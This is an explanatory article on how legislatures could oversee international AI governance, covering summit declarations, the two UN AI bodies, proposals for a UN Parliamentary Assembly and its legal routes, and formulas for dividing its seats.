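# Parliamentary oversight proposals for international AI governance

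## How governments make AI commitments abroad, and what legislatures can check

Parliamentary oversight is the process by which a legislature checks what the executive does. Legislators demand information, question ministers and publish reports, and in some cases they can withhold consent or funding. In international artificial intelligence (AI) governance, oversight tends to come late. Ministers and diplomats negotiate treaties, endorse summit declarations and vote to create new United Nations (UN) bodies, and their parliaments often see a text only once it is final.

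Several proposals would give legislators a role above the national level. One would create a UN Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators or elected representatives within the UN. Others would make more use of existing bodies, such as the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide association of national parliaments, or the parliamentary assemblies of the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A less ambitious option is for national parliaments to monitor more closely what their own ministers promise.

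### Why foreign affairs are hard to oversee

A legislature controls an executive through law, money, information and consent. Each of these works less well once a minister goes abroad.

At home, a government usually needs a statute, and therefore the legislature's votes, to fine companies or ban a product. If an international promise creates no legal duties, ministers can make it, keep it or let it lapse without the legislature's approval. Control over spending is a similarly weak check. Legislatures vote on the annual budget and can cut funding for a programme they dislike, but a summit declaration costs almost nothing, and a country's UN contribution typically reaches its parliament as one item in a much larger foreign affairs budget.

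Information about international negotiations is harder for legislatures to get because governments keep their negotiating positions secret from one another, and a minister who shares a draft with a parliamentary committee may also expose another government's position. Many constitutions require the legislature to approve some or all treaties. The vote usually comes after negotiations have ended, when members can accept or reject the text but not amend it, and when rejection would embarrass the government in front of its partners. Political commitments that are not legally binding rarely come to a vote.

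### Treaties, declarations and company pledges

Much therefore depends on the form a commitment takes. A state that signs a treaty declares an intention, but it is legally bound only once it ratifies, which gives its legislature time to act in between. The main example for AI is the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU signed that day and, according to the Council of Europe (2026), ratified on 15 May 2026, some twenty months later. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the directly elected European Parliament gave its consent between those dates, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions.

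Summit declarations go through a much quicker process. The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They are not based on a treaty, and each host government chooses the theme. All the texts that governments have endorsed at the summits are non-binding instruments, which create political but not legal obligations.

| Place | Date | Kind of text | Governments and organisations behind it |
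|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| | | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
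| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The group of signatories changes from one summit to the next. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China among the attendees, but China is absent from both intergovernmental texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The list of Paris signatories from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes China but not the United States or the United Kingdom. China, the United States and the United Kingdom all endorsed the New Delhi text. A parliament tracking its government's promises therefore has to read a new document with different partners after each summit, and sometimes its government has made no promise to track.

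The New Delhi declaration also contains little that a legislature could hold a minister to. In the version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the participants mostly "take note of" charters, platforms and guidelines, nearly all of them labelled "voluntary". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it. The declaration's heading gives the dates 18–19 February, the Wednesday and Thursday before. For the next summit, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and promises consultations with governments, businesses, researchers and civil society in the months beforehand.

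The EU's handling of the Paris statement shows how fast an executive can approve a text of this kind. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, used a written procedure, in which delegations vote by correspondence. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the vote opened on 5 February 2025 and closed at 19:09 the next day, with every delegation in favour. A national parliament that wanted to instruct its minister therefore had less than two days from the opening of the vote. On 7 February the secretariat circulated the text, with a small change to its title, as the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), marked LIMITE, which keeps a paper out of general publication. By comparison, the Framework Convention took the EU twenty months and required a parliamentary majority.

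Companies also make commitments at the summits. In Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, among them Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments on their most advanced models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promises to publish a safety framework. Update notes to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) indicate that more organisations had joined by February 2025. These pledges are the hardest for a legislature to oversee because the companies, rather than a minister, made them and have to keep them. Members can still ask a minister why the government welcomed them.

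### The two UN bodies on AI

The UN works more slowly and more formally. On 26 August 2025 its General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created two AI bodies in one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they produce a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report draws on existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for a seat, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two of any one nationality and no UN employees. The members come from universities, companies, civil society and the technical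 community, and must disclose their conflicts of interest. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

Governments made the final decision on these appointments through the General Assembly, which approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* describes the debate. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay opposed the list. The US representative invoked sovereignty and called both new bodies an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel's co-chairs update the Assembly on their work and hear its views up to twice a year. These sessions are similar to an official's appearance before a parliamentary committee, except that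 the co-chairs answer to diplomats rather than legislators.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which covers companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution does not mention parliaments. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in its article *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that the meeting took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The next is due in New York in May 2027.

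*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University paper (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), describes the Dialogue as a place to exchange practices and discuss the Panel's findings. Participants do not negotiate treaties there, so the summary of the Geneva meeting is general. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs observed "four areas of emerging convergence", including that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

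The 2027 round could matter more. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation that led to both bodies. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue in their present form. A parliament that wants to influence its government's position has until then to do so.

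### Three kinds of international body of legislators

Legislators from different countries already meet in many standing bodies, called international parliamentary institutions. These bodies vary considerably in their legal status and in how much attention governments must pay them.

Some international parliamentary bodies are organs of an international organisation. The organisation's founding treaty or a later agreement gives them a place in its structure, a budget and a defined relationship with the governments that run it. Examples are the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members sit in national parliaments, and the European Parliament, which is unusual because its members are directly elected and it shares in making law.

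An association's members are parliaments. The largest is the IPU, which was founded in 1889 and is separate from the UN. National parliaments send delegations to its meetings, so its resolutions carry some weight as the general view of parliaments, but no government has agreed to answer to it. Legislators join a network as individuals, as in Parliamentarians for Global Action, which campaigns on human rights and the rule of law. A network can act without any parliament's permission, but it represents only its members and gets results mainly through what they each do in their own countries.

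Parliamentary assemblies are an awkward fit for AI governance, because the AI summits have no organisation behind them that an assembly could belong to, and the UN has no parliamentary organ.

### A ladder of powers

The powers of these bodies, and those of a national parliament over an international commitment, fall on a rough scale from weak to strong.

1. Be informed. The executive tells legislators what it is negotiating or has agreed. After Bletchley, a British minister reported the outcome in a written statement to the UK Parliament. Information of this kind is worth far more before a text is final than after.
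2. Question. Legislators can demand answers in writing or in person, and can call ministers or officials before a committee. Somebody must have a duty to reply, or at least a strong political reason to.
3. Give an opinion. This is consultative power: the legislators adopt a formal view, and the body that takes the decision may ignore it.
4. Consent. The agreement cannot proceed without a favourable vote, as with the European Parliament and the Framework Convention.
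5. Control a budget. Legislators can grant, cut or refuse the money on which an institution runs. There is little to hold on to here in the UN's AI work, since the Global Dialogue received no new money from the regular UN budget and relies on existing staff and voluntary contributions.

A legislature can have a strong power but lack a weaker one. For example, its members may have the right to reject a treaty but no right to see its drafts, so they vote without knowing what the alternatives were.

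### Whether governments already answer for what they agree

The case for oversight above the national level begins with the distance between voters and decisions. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, by the Stockholm University political scientists Erman and Furendal, applies a common test from democratic theory: the people whom a decision affects should have a direct or indirect say in it, on equal terms. Global institutions tend to fail this test because citizens struggle to follow, let alone influence, processes several levels removed from their lives. Erman and Furendal think AI makes matters worse because the non-state actors with the most influence are technology companies, which represent only themselves. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar complaint at the first Global Dialogue, where he called AI an experiment on our societies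 "without a plan, and without consent", as quoted in the United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. A national parliament can question its own minister about that minister's share of a joint decision, but it cannot summon the co-chairs of the Dialogue or the host of a summit. A group of legislators from many countries, including opposition members, could at least ask for answers about the whole decision.

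One objection to an international assembly is that governments already answer to parliaments at home. Erman and Furendal's own account of indirect authorisation supports this objection: voters authorise a body directly, that body delegates authority to another, and the second body can then act on the voters' behalf. A minister at an AI summit has this kind of mandate if an elected parliament can remove the government that sent her. An international assembly would add another layer of representatives, in most designs people whom voters elected to do other work, and could make it harder to tell whom to blame for a bad agreement. The objection is serious, and the case for another body is weak where a parliament learns of a text in time and can press its minister. But indirect authorisation fails if the parliament hears of the text only afterwards, and it never existed for people in the many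 countries whose governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration without facing a freely elected parliament. An international assembly would not fully solve this second problem, because delegates from those countries would sit in it.

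## The proposed UN Parliamentary Assembly and its role in AI governance

The proposed UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA) would give the UN a second chamber alongside the General Assembly, whose delegates represent their governments. Supporters have argued for such a chamber in various forms for more than a century, and some have recently presented it as a way to supervise international controls on AI.

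### From the League of Nations to the 2007 campaign

At the Versailles peace talks after the First World War, the British delegation suggested including a world parliament in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor (Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, *Milestones*). *A World Parliament* (Leinen and Bummel, 2024) also discusses a German plan for the League's constitution. The governments instead chose an assembly of their own delegates, and the UN's founders did the same in 1945.

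In November 1945, a month after the UN Charter came into force, the British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin told the House of Commons that somebody should study a directly elected world assembly. Albert Einstein then published an open letter calling for direct elections of UN delegates. Louis Sohn, a lawyer who had been at the San Francisco conference that founded the UN, made the more practical suggestion that the General Assembly could set up a parliamentary assembly itself under Article 22 of the Charter, without amending the Charter. Supporters still favour this route as a first step.

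Interest in a UNPA faded during the Cold War and revived in the 1990s. A committee of the Canadian House of Commons recommended in 1993 that Canada support one, and a year later Erskine Childers and Brian Urquhart, two experts on the UN, endorsed the idea in a study of UN reform. The current campaign began in April 2007 with the backing of about 400 members of parliament from 70 countries. Democracy Without Borders, a civil society organisation, runs its secretariat.

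More than 1,800 current and former members of parliament have endorsed a UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA), according to the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *Support*. The campaign's *Supporters* lists 735 sitting members and 1,121 former ones, from 138 countries, so three in five no longer have a vote in any parliament. The campaign estimates that the sitting members represent 119 million people, or about 1.5% of the world's population. The total has grown slowly, since it had already passed 1,500 before 2020. Public opinion looks more favorable. In a survey of 18 G20 countries that the campaign cites, 52% of respondents supported a UNPA, 11% opposed it, and more than a third did neither.

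Governments have expressed sympathy for a UNPA but done little to advance it. The Swiss government viewed the idea favourably in an official report soon after the campaign's launch, and foreign ministers of Malta and Malaysia have endorsed it. Parliaments have been more supportive, including both chambers of Argentina's congress, the Pan-African Parliament and the Latin American Parliament. On 5 July 2018 the European Parliament called on EU governments to support a UNPA, but its recommendation was not binding. The campaign's list of milestones includes no General Assembly resolution on a UNPA and no draft of one from any government. The IPU's secretary-general argued in 2005 that a separate assembly made little practical or political sense.

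### Three legal routes

Governments could create a UNPA through a General Assembly vote, a separate treaty or an amendment to the UN Charter. The routes differ in who can block them and how much power the new body could have.

Article 22 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to establish "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary for the performance of its functions". *The implementation of a UN Parliamentary Assembly*, by the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, describes how the General Assembly would start a preparatory process, in which states would work out the UNPA's statutes, and then vote to adopt them. The Campaign points out that neither the Security Council nor its five permanent members would have a veto. Under the Charter, an ordinary question needs a majority of the members present and voting. Members can decide that a question is important enough to need a two-thirds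 majority, and funding the new body would need one in any case, as all budget decisions do.

The General Assembly could create a UNPA by resolution, as it did with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI, but it could not give the UNPA powers that it does not have itself. The General Assembly can discuss almost anything within the UN's remit and make recommendations, but outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs it can rarely bind a state. A UNPA under Article 22 could therefore receive reports, question UN officials and give opinions. The General Assembly could promise to consult it on the UN budget but would still have to make the decision itself. A United Nations study of practice under Article 22 describes subsidiary bodies as subordinate to the General Assembly, so a later majority could narrow the UNPA's mandate or abolish it.

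A group of like-minded governments could begin with a separate treaty, without waiting for the rest. They would negotiate the statutes, and the treaty would enter into force once a set number of countries had ratified it. Andrew Strauss, an American law professor, has suggested that 20 or 30 economically and geographically diverse countries would be enough. The new assembly would then need a cooperation agreement with the UN, which the General Assembly would have to adopt. The new assembly's rights inside the UN again could not exceed those of the General Assembly.

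A treaty can place stronger obligations than a resolution on the countries that join it. They could promise, for example, to send ministers to answer the assembly's questions or to reply to its findings within three months. Countries that do not join would have no obligations to the assembly, and fewer governments are likely to join if the treaty demands more of them.

Only a Charter amendment could make a UNPA a principal organ of the UN, equal in standing to the General Assembly. Two-thirds of the UN's members must support an amendment, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 member states, that means 129 ratifications, and the United States, China or Russia could each block the amendment by refusing to ratify it. An amendment could give the assembly any power the states chose, including consent power and control over the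 budget.

### A modest start and a world parliament

In *The proposal of a UN Parliamentary Assembly*, the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly hopes to make the UNPA easier to establish by starting it as a largely consultative body, then expanding its powers as its democratic legitimacy increases. Each state could either send members of its national parliament or hold direct elections, with direct elections everywhere as the eventual goal. Once voters elect all its members, the assembly could, under certain conditions, adopt universally binding rules together with the General Assembly.

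The Carnegie Council's *A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly Could Drive Global Innovation*, an article from the campaign's early years, argues that starting with a consultative body would make it easier for governments to take part in creating the assembly. In 2006, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe suggested starting even smaller, with an experimental parliamentary committee that would advise the General Assembly's committees.

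In *The parliament of the world*, published in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, Deplano (2020), a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, examines the model that the European Parliament endorsed in 2018, in which a UNPA is a principal organ of the UN, represents the world's peoples directly and passes binding legislation. She concludes that the changes this would require are so radical that they would in effect repudiate the UN and replace it with a new system of international cooperation.

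Two facts in her article show why. The San Francisco conference considered and rejected a Philippine proposal to let the General Assembly make law, so the founders deliberately left the UN without a legislature. The Charter also does not require member states to be democracies, so a chamber meant to represent citizens would face the problem of delegations from unfree countries. To solve it, the UN would have to judge its members' elections, which no state agreed to when it joined.

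The campaign replies that nobody has to accept all of this now. In *A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*, a policy review for Democracy Without Borders, Brauer and Bummel (2020) call the proposal pragmatic and achievable under current conditions, and describe "a modest start that paves the way to incremental development". This answers the charge that a UNPA is impossible, because Deplano's argument concerns binding legislation and a new principal organ, and an advisory assembly under Article 22 involves neither.

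But Brauer and Bummel also expect the process to end in a directly elected world parliament and an overhaul of the UN. They and Deplano largely agree about how much would have to change, but disagree about whether that is a reason to begin. An advisory UNPA could gain prestige, better staff and the habit of being consulted without any change to the Charter. It could not gain a vote that binds states in the same way, because the General Assembly has no such vote to share. That would require a Charter amendment, which any permanent member could block by refusing to ratify it. Creating the assembly under Article 22 avoids this obstacle only at the start. Because the campaign has openly stated that its goal is a world parliament, governments that oppose that goal also have a reason to oppose an advisory assembly.

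Supporters often cite the European Parliament, which began in the 1950s as an advisory body of national legislators and held its first direct elections in 1979. Its history shows that an assembly can grow, but the member states had already agreed to pool some of their lawmaking, and each major increase in the parliament's powers required a treaty that all of them ratified.

### The Second Charter and the campaign for Article 109

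The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) sets out what a powerful UNPA would look like. It is a complete redraft of the 1945 text, with comments, by a group of lawyers, academics and former officials that included Andrew Strauss and Andreas Bummel, who runs Democracy Without Borders. The drafters did not negotiate it with governments and call it a work in progress.

The draft makes a Parliamentary Assembly one of the UN's principal organs. It would have between 400 and 800 members, with a maximum of 600 for the first ten years, and a separate protocol would divide the seats by a formula tied to population. Members would serve at most two four-year terms. Unlike the ambassadors in the General Assembly, they could not hold executive office or follow instructions from a government.

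Its powers reach the top of the ladder:

- It would oversee the UN's councils, other organs and agencies alongside the General Assembly, and receive their reports.
- It could send recommendations to individual states, which would have to report what they had done or explain why they had done nothing.
- The UN budget would take effect only with its final approval. In the General Assembly, the budget would also need the votes of a majority of the ten largest contributors.
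- The two assemblies, with two-thirds majorities in each, could put a Security Council resolution into effect despite a permanent member's veto.
- In an emergency that threatened the survival of all or part of humanity, the two assemblies could pass resolutions binding on every state, with four-fifths majorities in each. These could apply directly to companies and other non-state actors, and the International Court of Justice could review them.

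Deplano describes the UN under this proposal more accurately than the drafters, who maintain that it would remain an intergovernmental organisation because the General Assembly keeps its functions. The drafters themselves write in the preamble that the 1945 Charter has been "replaced". Emergency resolutions would override conflicting treaties, and a state could be outvoted on them, which would make the UN a very different organisation from the one that state joined.

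The drafters' best hope of getting governments to discuss their text is Article 109 of the present Charter, which provides for a conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members can call one. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026), an opinion article in favour of such a conference, stresses that the permanent members can veto neither the conference nor its decisions. They would still have to ratify any changes it proposed. States have never held a review conference in the Charter's 81 years, and the few amendments they have made mostly enlarged UN councils.

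The Article 109 Coalition, which took that name in September 2025, is trying to change this. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the General Assembly approves a conference in 2027 and the conference opens in 2030. Truthdig lists Kazakhstan, The Gambia and Romania among the states in favour and reports that Brazil, India and South Africa have jointly urged a conference. In June 2026 the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, joined the call, according to the coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026).

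Supporters of a conference do not necessarily support a UNPA, however. Brazil and India have long wanted permanent seats on the Security Council, and the Club de Madrid spoke of rebalancing power and raising resources. The parliamentary proposal does have some support in this circle. According to the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, Helen Clark, the former prime minister of New Zealand, said at the coalition's launch that she was "attracted by the concept of a formal Parliamentary Assembly". A working group of the Club de Madrid's commission on democracy has also referred to a UNPA, according to We The Peoples, a campaign for public participation at the UN. The proposal would have to compete for attention with Security Council reform, which matters far more to most governments.

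The coalition cites AI as a reason for reform. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* lists rapid AI development among the crises that justify a review, along with climate change, nuclear risk and pandemics. Democracy Without Borders reported that speakers at the launch said much the same. In January 2026 the coalition's director, Heba Aly, told the global development news organisation Devex that the UN was unable to address AI. None of these statements proposes a rule or an institution for AI.

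The Second Charter contains even less on AI. Its preamble, its list of the UN's purposes and its articles on the two assemblies do not mention it. The closest the purposes come is a promise of access to technology. By contrast, the Charter would give the environment its own 54-member council. Work on the project has since turned to other matters. The Global Governance Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter* (2025) announced further protocols on a UN peace force and on disarmament. The emergency power could in principle cover an AI disaster, since its wording is not limited to any particular danger, but it would not help with the ordinary supervision of AI companies.

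### The plan for an AI Assembly

Democracy Without Borders proposes a more specific plan in *Global governance of AI and a UN Parliamentary Assembly*. The text is undated, but it refers to a world conference in 2023 as a future event, so it predates both UN bodies on AI. It argues that the risks of AI, which include disinformation, autonomous weapons, job losses and the loss of control over a superintelligent system, make global rules necessary, and that someone must supervise the institutions that enforce them.

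Under the plan, a world conference with governments, companies and civil society would lead to a negotiating committee, which would draft a UN Framework Convention on AI. A protocol would follow. The convention would be separate from the Council of Europe's treaty of almost the same name. A framework convention usually contains general principles and sets up institutions, and governments add detailed duties later in protocols, as with the UN's climate convention.

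The regime would have three institutions. An Intergovernmental Panel on AI would give scientific, technical and policy advice. An AI Global Authority would carry out inspections, including of military uses. A parliamentary body would oversee the entire regime. Since no UNPA exists, Democracy Without Borders suggests a dedicated AI Assembly for the time being. If governments later created a UNPA, it could take over the work, and the convention could include a clause providing for this.

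The plan draws on *Effective, Timely and Global*, a joint report by the One World Trust, a British charity, and an AI working group of the World Federalist Movement, an association that supports stronger global institutions. The movement later advanced a version of it in the negotiations on the Pact for the Future, the UN agreement of September 2024. The movement asked for a world conference in 2025, followed by negotiations on a framework convention, and cited the UN's climate convention and law of the sea treaty as models. Its short submission did not mention a parliamentary body.

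Governments have since built a weaker version of one part of the plan. The UN's Scientific Panel resembles the proposed expert panel, but it is not allowed to prescribe policy or deal with military AI. The UN has no convention on AI and no inspectorate. The IPU's *Global governance of AI*, a briefing for members of parliament, describes the two new bodies as primarily consultative, without authority to set binding rules for governments or the industry. An AI Assembly set up today would supervise a yearly report and a two-day meeting.

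According to its *AI Global Governance*, the One World Trust, one of the plan's original backers, still takes part in the UN process but has also joined a coalition for a "Baruch Plan" on AI. It fears that the present process is too slow and may lack the means of enforcement. The name refers to a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which failed in the UN when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree.

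### An inspection report before the assembly

A hypothetical case shows what a UNPA could do if the rest of the plan existed. Inspectors from the AI Global Authority visit a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, and find that it trained a new model without the safety tests a protocol requires. The governments on the authority's board ask the company to correct this but set no deadline, and part of the inspectors' report is confidential. The last column of the table follows the Second Charter because it is the most detailed draft of an amended Charter.

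| What the assembly might try | Subsidiary organ under Article 22 | Separate treaty | Amended Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the report | Only if the authority or a government shares it | From member governments, if the treaty obliges them to share it | Yes, if the authority is a UN organ, but with no express right to confidential parts |
| Question those involved | By invitation | Ministers of member countries, if the treaty obliges them to attend; the authority's head by agreement | The authority, as part of general oversight; no express power to summon the company |
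| Give an opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make a government respond | No | Member countries only, if the treaty requires a reply | Yes, every UN member that receives a recommendation |
| Order the company to stop | No | Only through member governments that have agreed to enforce such orders | Only in a threat to human survival, with four-fifths of both assemblies |

Under Article 22, the likely result is a public hearing and a critical resolution. The General Assembly could take up the resolution and recommend a deadline, which the company's home government could ignore. The hearing might still be useful, because a member of the parliamentary assembly who also sits in that country's parliament could question the responsible minister there about the findings. The government has a duty to answer to that parliament, which can also change the law. The hearing would be far less useful if the important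 pages were confidential, and companies and governments would both have reasons to keep them confidential.

Under a separate treaty, the assembly's power would depend on whether the developer's home country had joined. If it had, its minister might have to appear and explain why the board set no deadline. If it had not, the assembly could research and campaign but could not compel the minister to appear. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, voted against even the appointment of the UN's Scientific Panel. It seems unlikely to accept an assembly that can summon its officials, and just as unlikely to accept the inspections.

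The amended Charter gives the assembly substantial powers, but they are poorly suited to this case. Missing safety tests at one company would probably not count as a threat to human survival. Even if they did, a binding resolution would need the votes of 155 of the 193 states in the full General Assembly and 480 members of a 600-seat Parliamentary Assembly, so 39 states could block it. For lesser breaches, the assembly could send a recommendation to the home government and demand a reply. Its budget power would be of little use, because cutting the authority's funding would hurt the inspectors and benefit the developer.

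The wording of the AI convention could matter more than any of these routes. The countries that create the authority can decide who supervises it and could give the AI Assembly rights that the General Assembly could never grant: access to confidential findings under rules of secrecy, a vote on the authority's budget or the appointment of its director, and a deadline for the board to reply to a resolution. With the transfer clause that Democracy Without Borders suggests, a UNPA could later inherit those rights over the authority, even if the UNPA began as an advisory body. The plan lists only oversight, scrutiny and democratic input as the assembly's tasks. It does not specify what the assembly could see, whom it could summon or which decisions would need its consent.

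## Who would sit in a world assembly, and how seats would be divided

Before a UNPA could use any of its powers, governments would have to agree on how each country chooses its members and how many it sends. The selection method affects members' independence and whom they answer to, while the division of seats determines which countries could pass or block a measure.

### Legislators, elected members and citizens drawn by lot

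The cheapest option is to recruit members from national parliaments, because no country needs to hold a new election. Delegates can also question ministers at home about what happened at the UN. But they do the work on top of a full-time job, and they owe the seat to colleagues in their party. The Global Governance Forum's draft Second Charter, like the campaign, leaves the method to each state, but if a legislature chooses the delegates itself, they must reflect its party groups as closely as possible. The drafters suggest a secret ballot, so that legislators can vote for the most capable candidates without pressure from their parties.

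Under the draft, delegates keep their UN seats for the full four years even if they lose their seats at home, and they have the same legal immunities as UN staff. This makes them more independent but less accountable, because nobody at home can remove them during the term. Delegates who have left their national parliament also can no longer question its ministers.

Direct elections would make members answer to voters but would cost much more, since every country would have to run a ballot and candidates would have to campaign among millions of people. The UNPA Campaign's *How could ordinary citizens play a part in the activities of a Parliamentary Assembly?* says that citizens could contact and lobby their delegate, which they cannot easily do with an ambassador. This would be difficult in large countries. With the 17 seats that the Global Governance Forum proposes for India, each member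 would represent about 85 million people, roughly thirty times as many as a member of India's lower house. The two-term limit also means that second-term members would not face voters again.

A third method is to draw ordinary citizens by lot, as courts do with juries. Members of a citizens' assembly hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question in small groups and adopt recommendations. Civil society groups have proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI. The Second Charter provides for citizens' assemblies to supplement the parliamentary one, and Democracy Without Borders has proposed a permanent framework for them at the UN. At the presentation of that framework, Caroline Vernaillen of the campaign group Democracy International said that the world has no population register to draw from and that language, technology and visa rules keep many people out. She cited a 2021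 civil society assembly on climate as evidence that organisers can overcome these obstacles.

People drawn by lot have no party to please or political career to protect, though a repressive government could still punish them when they return. The organisers would have to pay for travel, interpreters and lost wages, but only while the assembly meets. Accountability is the weak point, because nobody elected the participants or can vote them out. Overseeing an AI agreement also requires checking a year later what the government has done, which a standing body can do far more easily than participants who have gone home. A citizens' assembly is better suited to advising such a body than to replacing it.

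### The formula behind the seat rules

Most proposals for dividing seats by population are versions of one formula. If an assembly has S seats and a country has p inhabitants, then

seats = S × pᵃ ÷ (the sum of pᵃ for all countries)

The exponent a determines how much population counts. If it is 0, every country has the same number of seats, as in the General Assembly. If it is 1, seats are proportional to population. Between 0 and 1, the result is "degressively proportional", meaning that a larger country has more seats, but each of them represents more people. The square root rule uses an exponent of 0.5, so a country with four times the population has twice the seats.

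Lionel Penrose, a British professor, proposed the square root in 1946 because the chance that one voter tips a close election falls with the square root of the number of voters. If each country casts all its votes as a block, voting weights based on the square root therefore give every voter in the world equal influence. This argument does not apply to a UNPA, whose members would vote individually. There the square root is a compromise between treating states equally and treating citizens equally, and governments could just as well choose another exponent.

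Supporters have rarely asked for strict proportionality. The Czech president Václav Havel came close at the UN Millennium Summit in 2000, when he suggested an elected chamber in which the number of delegates would "roughly correspond to the size of the nations" (quoted in the UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*). The campaign's *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* rejects a directly proportional rule for now, because the 128 least populous states would together have only about 8% of the delegates.

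### Six countries under four rules

The table divides 600 seats, the Second Charter's initial maximum, using UN population estimates for 2023. The number of residents per seat is in brackets. Equal representation gives each of the 193 states three seats and leaves 21 unassigned.

| Country | Population | Equal seats | Proportional | Square root | Second Charter draft protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
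| India | 1,438 million | 3 (479 million) | 107 (13.4 million) | 28 (51.4 million) | 17 (84.6 million) |
| China | 1,423 million | 3 (474 million) | 105 (13.5 million) | 28 (50.8 million) | 17 (83.7 million) |
| United States | 343 million | 3 (114 million) | 25 (13.7 million) | 14 (24.5 million) | 9 (38.2 million) |
| Germany | 85 million | 3 (28.2 million) | 6 (14.1 million) | 7 (12.1 million) | 5 (16.9 million) |
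| Kenya | 55 million | 3 (18.4 million) | 4 (13.8 million) | 5 (11.1 million) | 5 (11.1 million) |
| Tuvalu | 9,800 | 3 (3,300) | 0 | 0 | 2 (4,900) |

The square root column divides 600 seats in proportion to the square root of each state's population. For Kenya, the square root of the population in millions is about 7.4, and the total for all 193 states is about 819. Kenya's share is therefore 5.4 seats, which rounds to five. Tuvalu's share is about a fourteenth of a seat, so any rule based on population needs a guaranteed minimum to give the smallest states a seat.

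A lottery among everyone in the world would, on average, give each country the number of seats shown in the proportional column. About one in 1,400 citizens' assemblies of 600 people chosen this way would include someone from Tuvalu, unless the organisers reserved places for small countries.

### The campaign's models and the draft protocol

In 2009 Andreas Bummel compared four models of a world assembly in a study summarised in the UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009). The assemblies have between 675 and 809 members, and each country has at least two seats so that both the majority and the minority in its parliament can send someone. Two models divide seats mainly by population. The other two also count a country's share of the UN budget, as a measure of economic strength. Across the models the UNPA Campaign cites, China's share of the seats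 ranges from 3% to 10% and India's from 2.8% to 9%.

The Second Charter also gives each country at least two seats and no country more than 10% of the total. An illustrative table in the Global Governance Forum's comments on the 2024 draft divides 800 seats and gives India and China 76 between them. The protocol that followed has 600 seats and gives them 34. With a different formula, the two largest countries lose more than half their seats, although the total falls by only a quarter.

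That protocol, also by the Global Governance Forum, uses the 2.5th root of the population, equivalent to an exponent of 0.4:

seats = 0.0037 × p^0.4, rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of two

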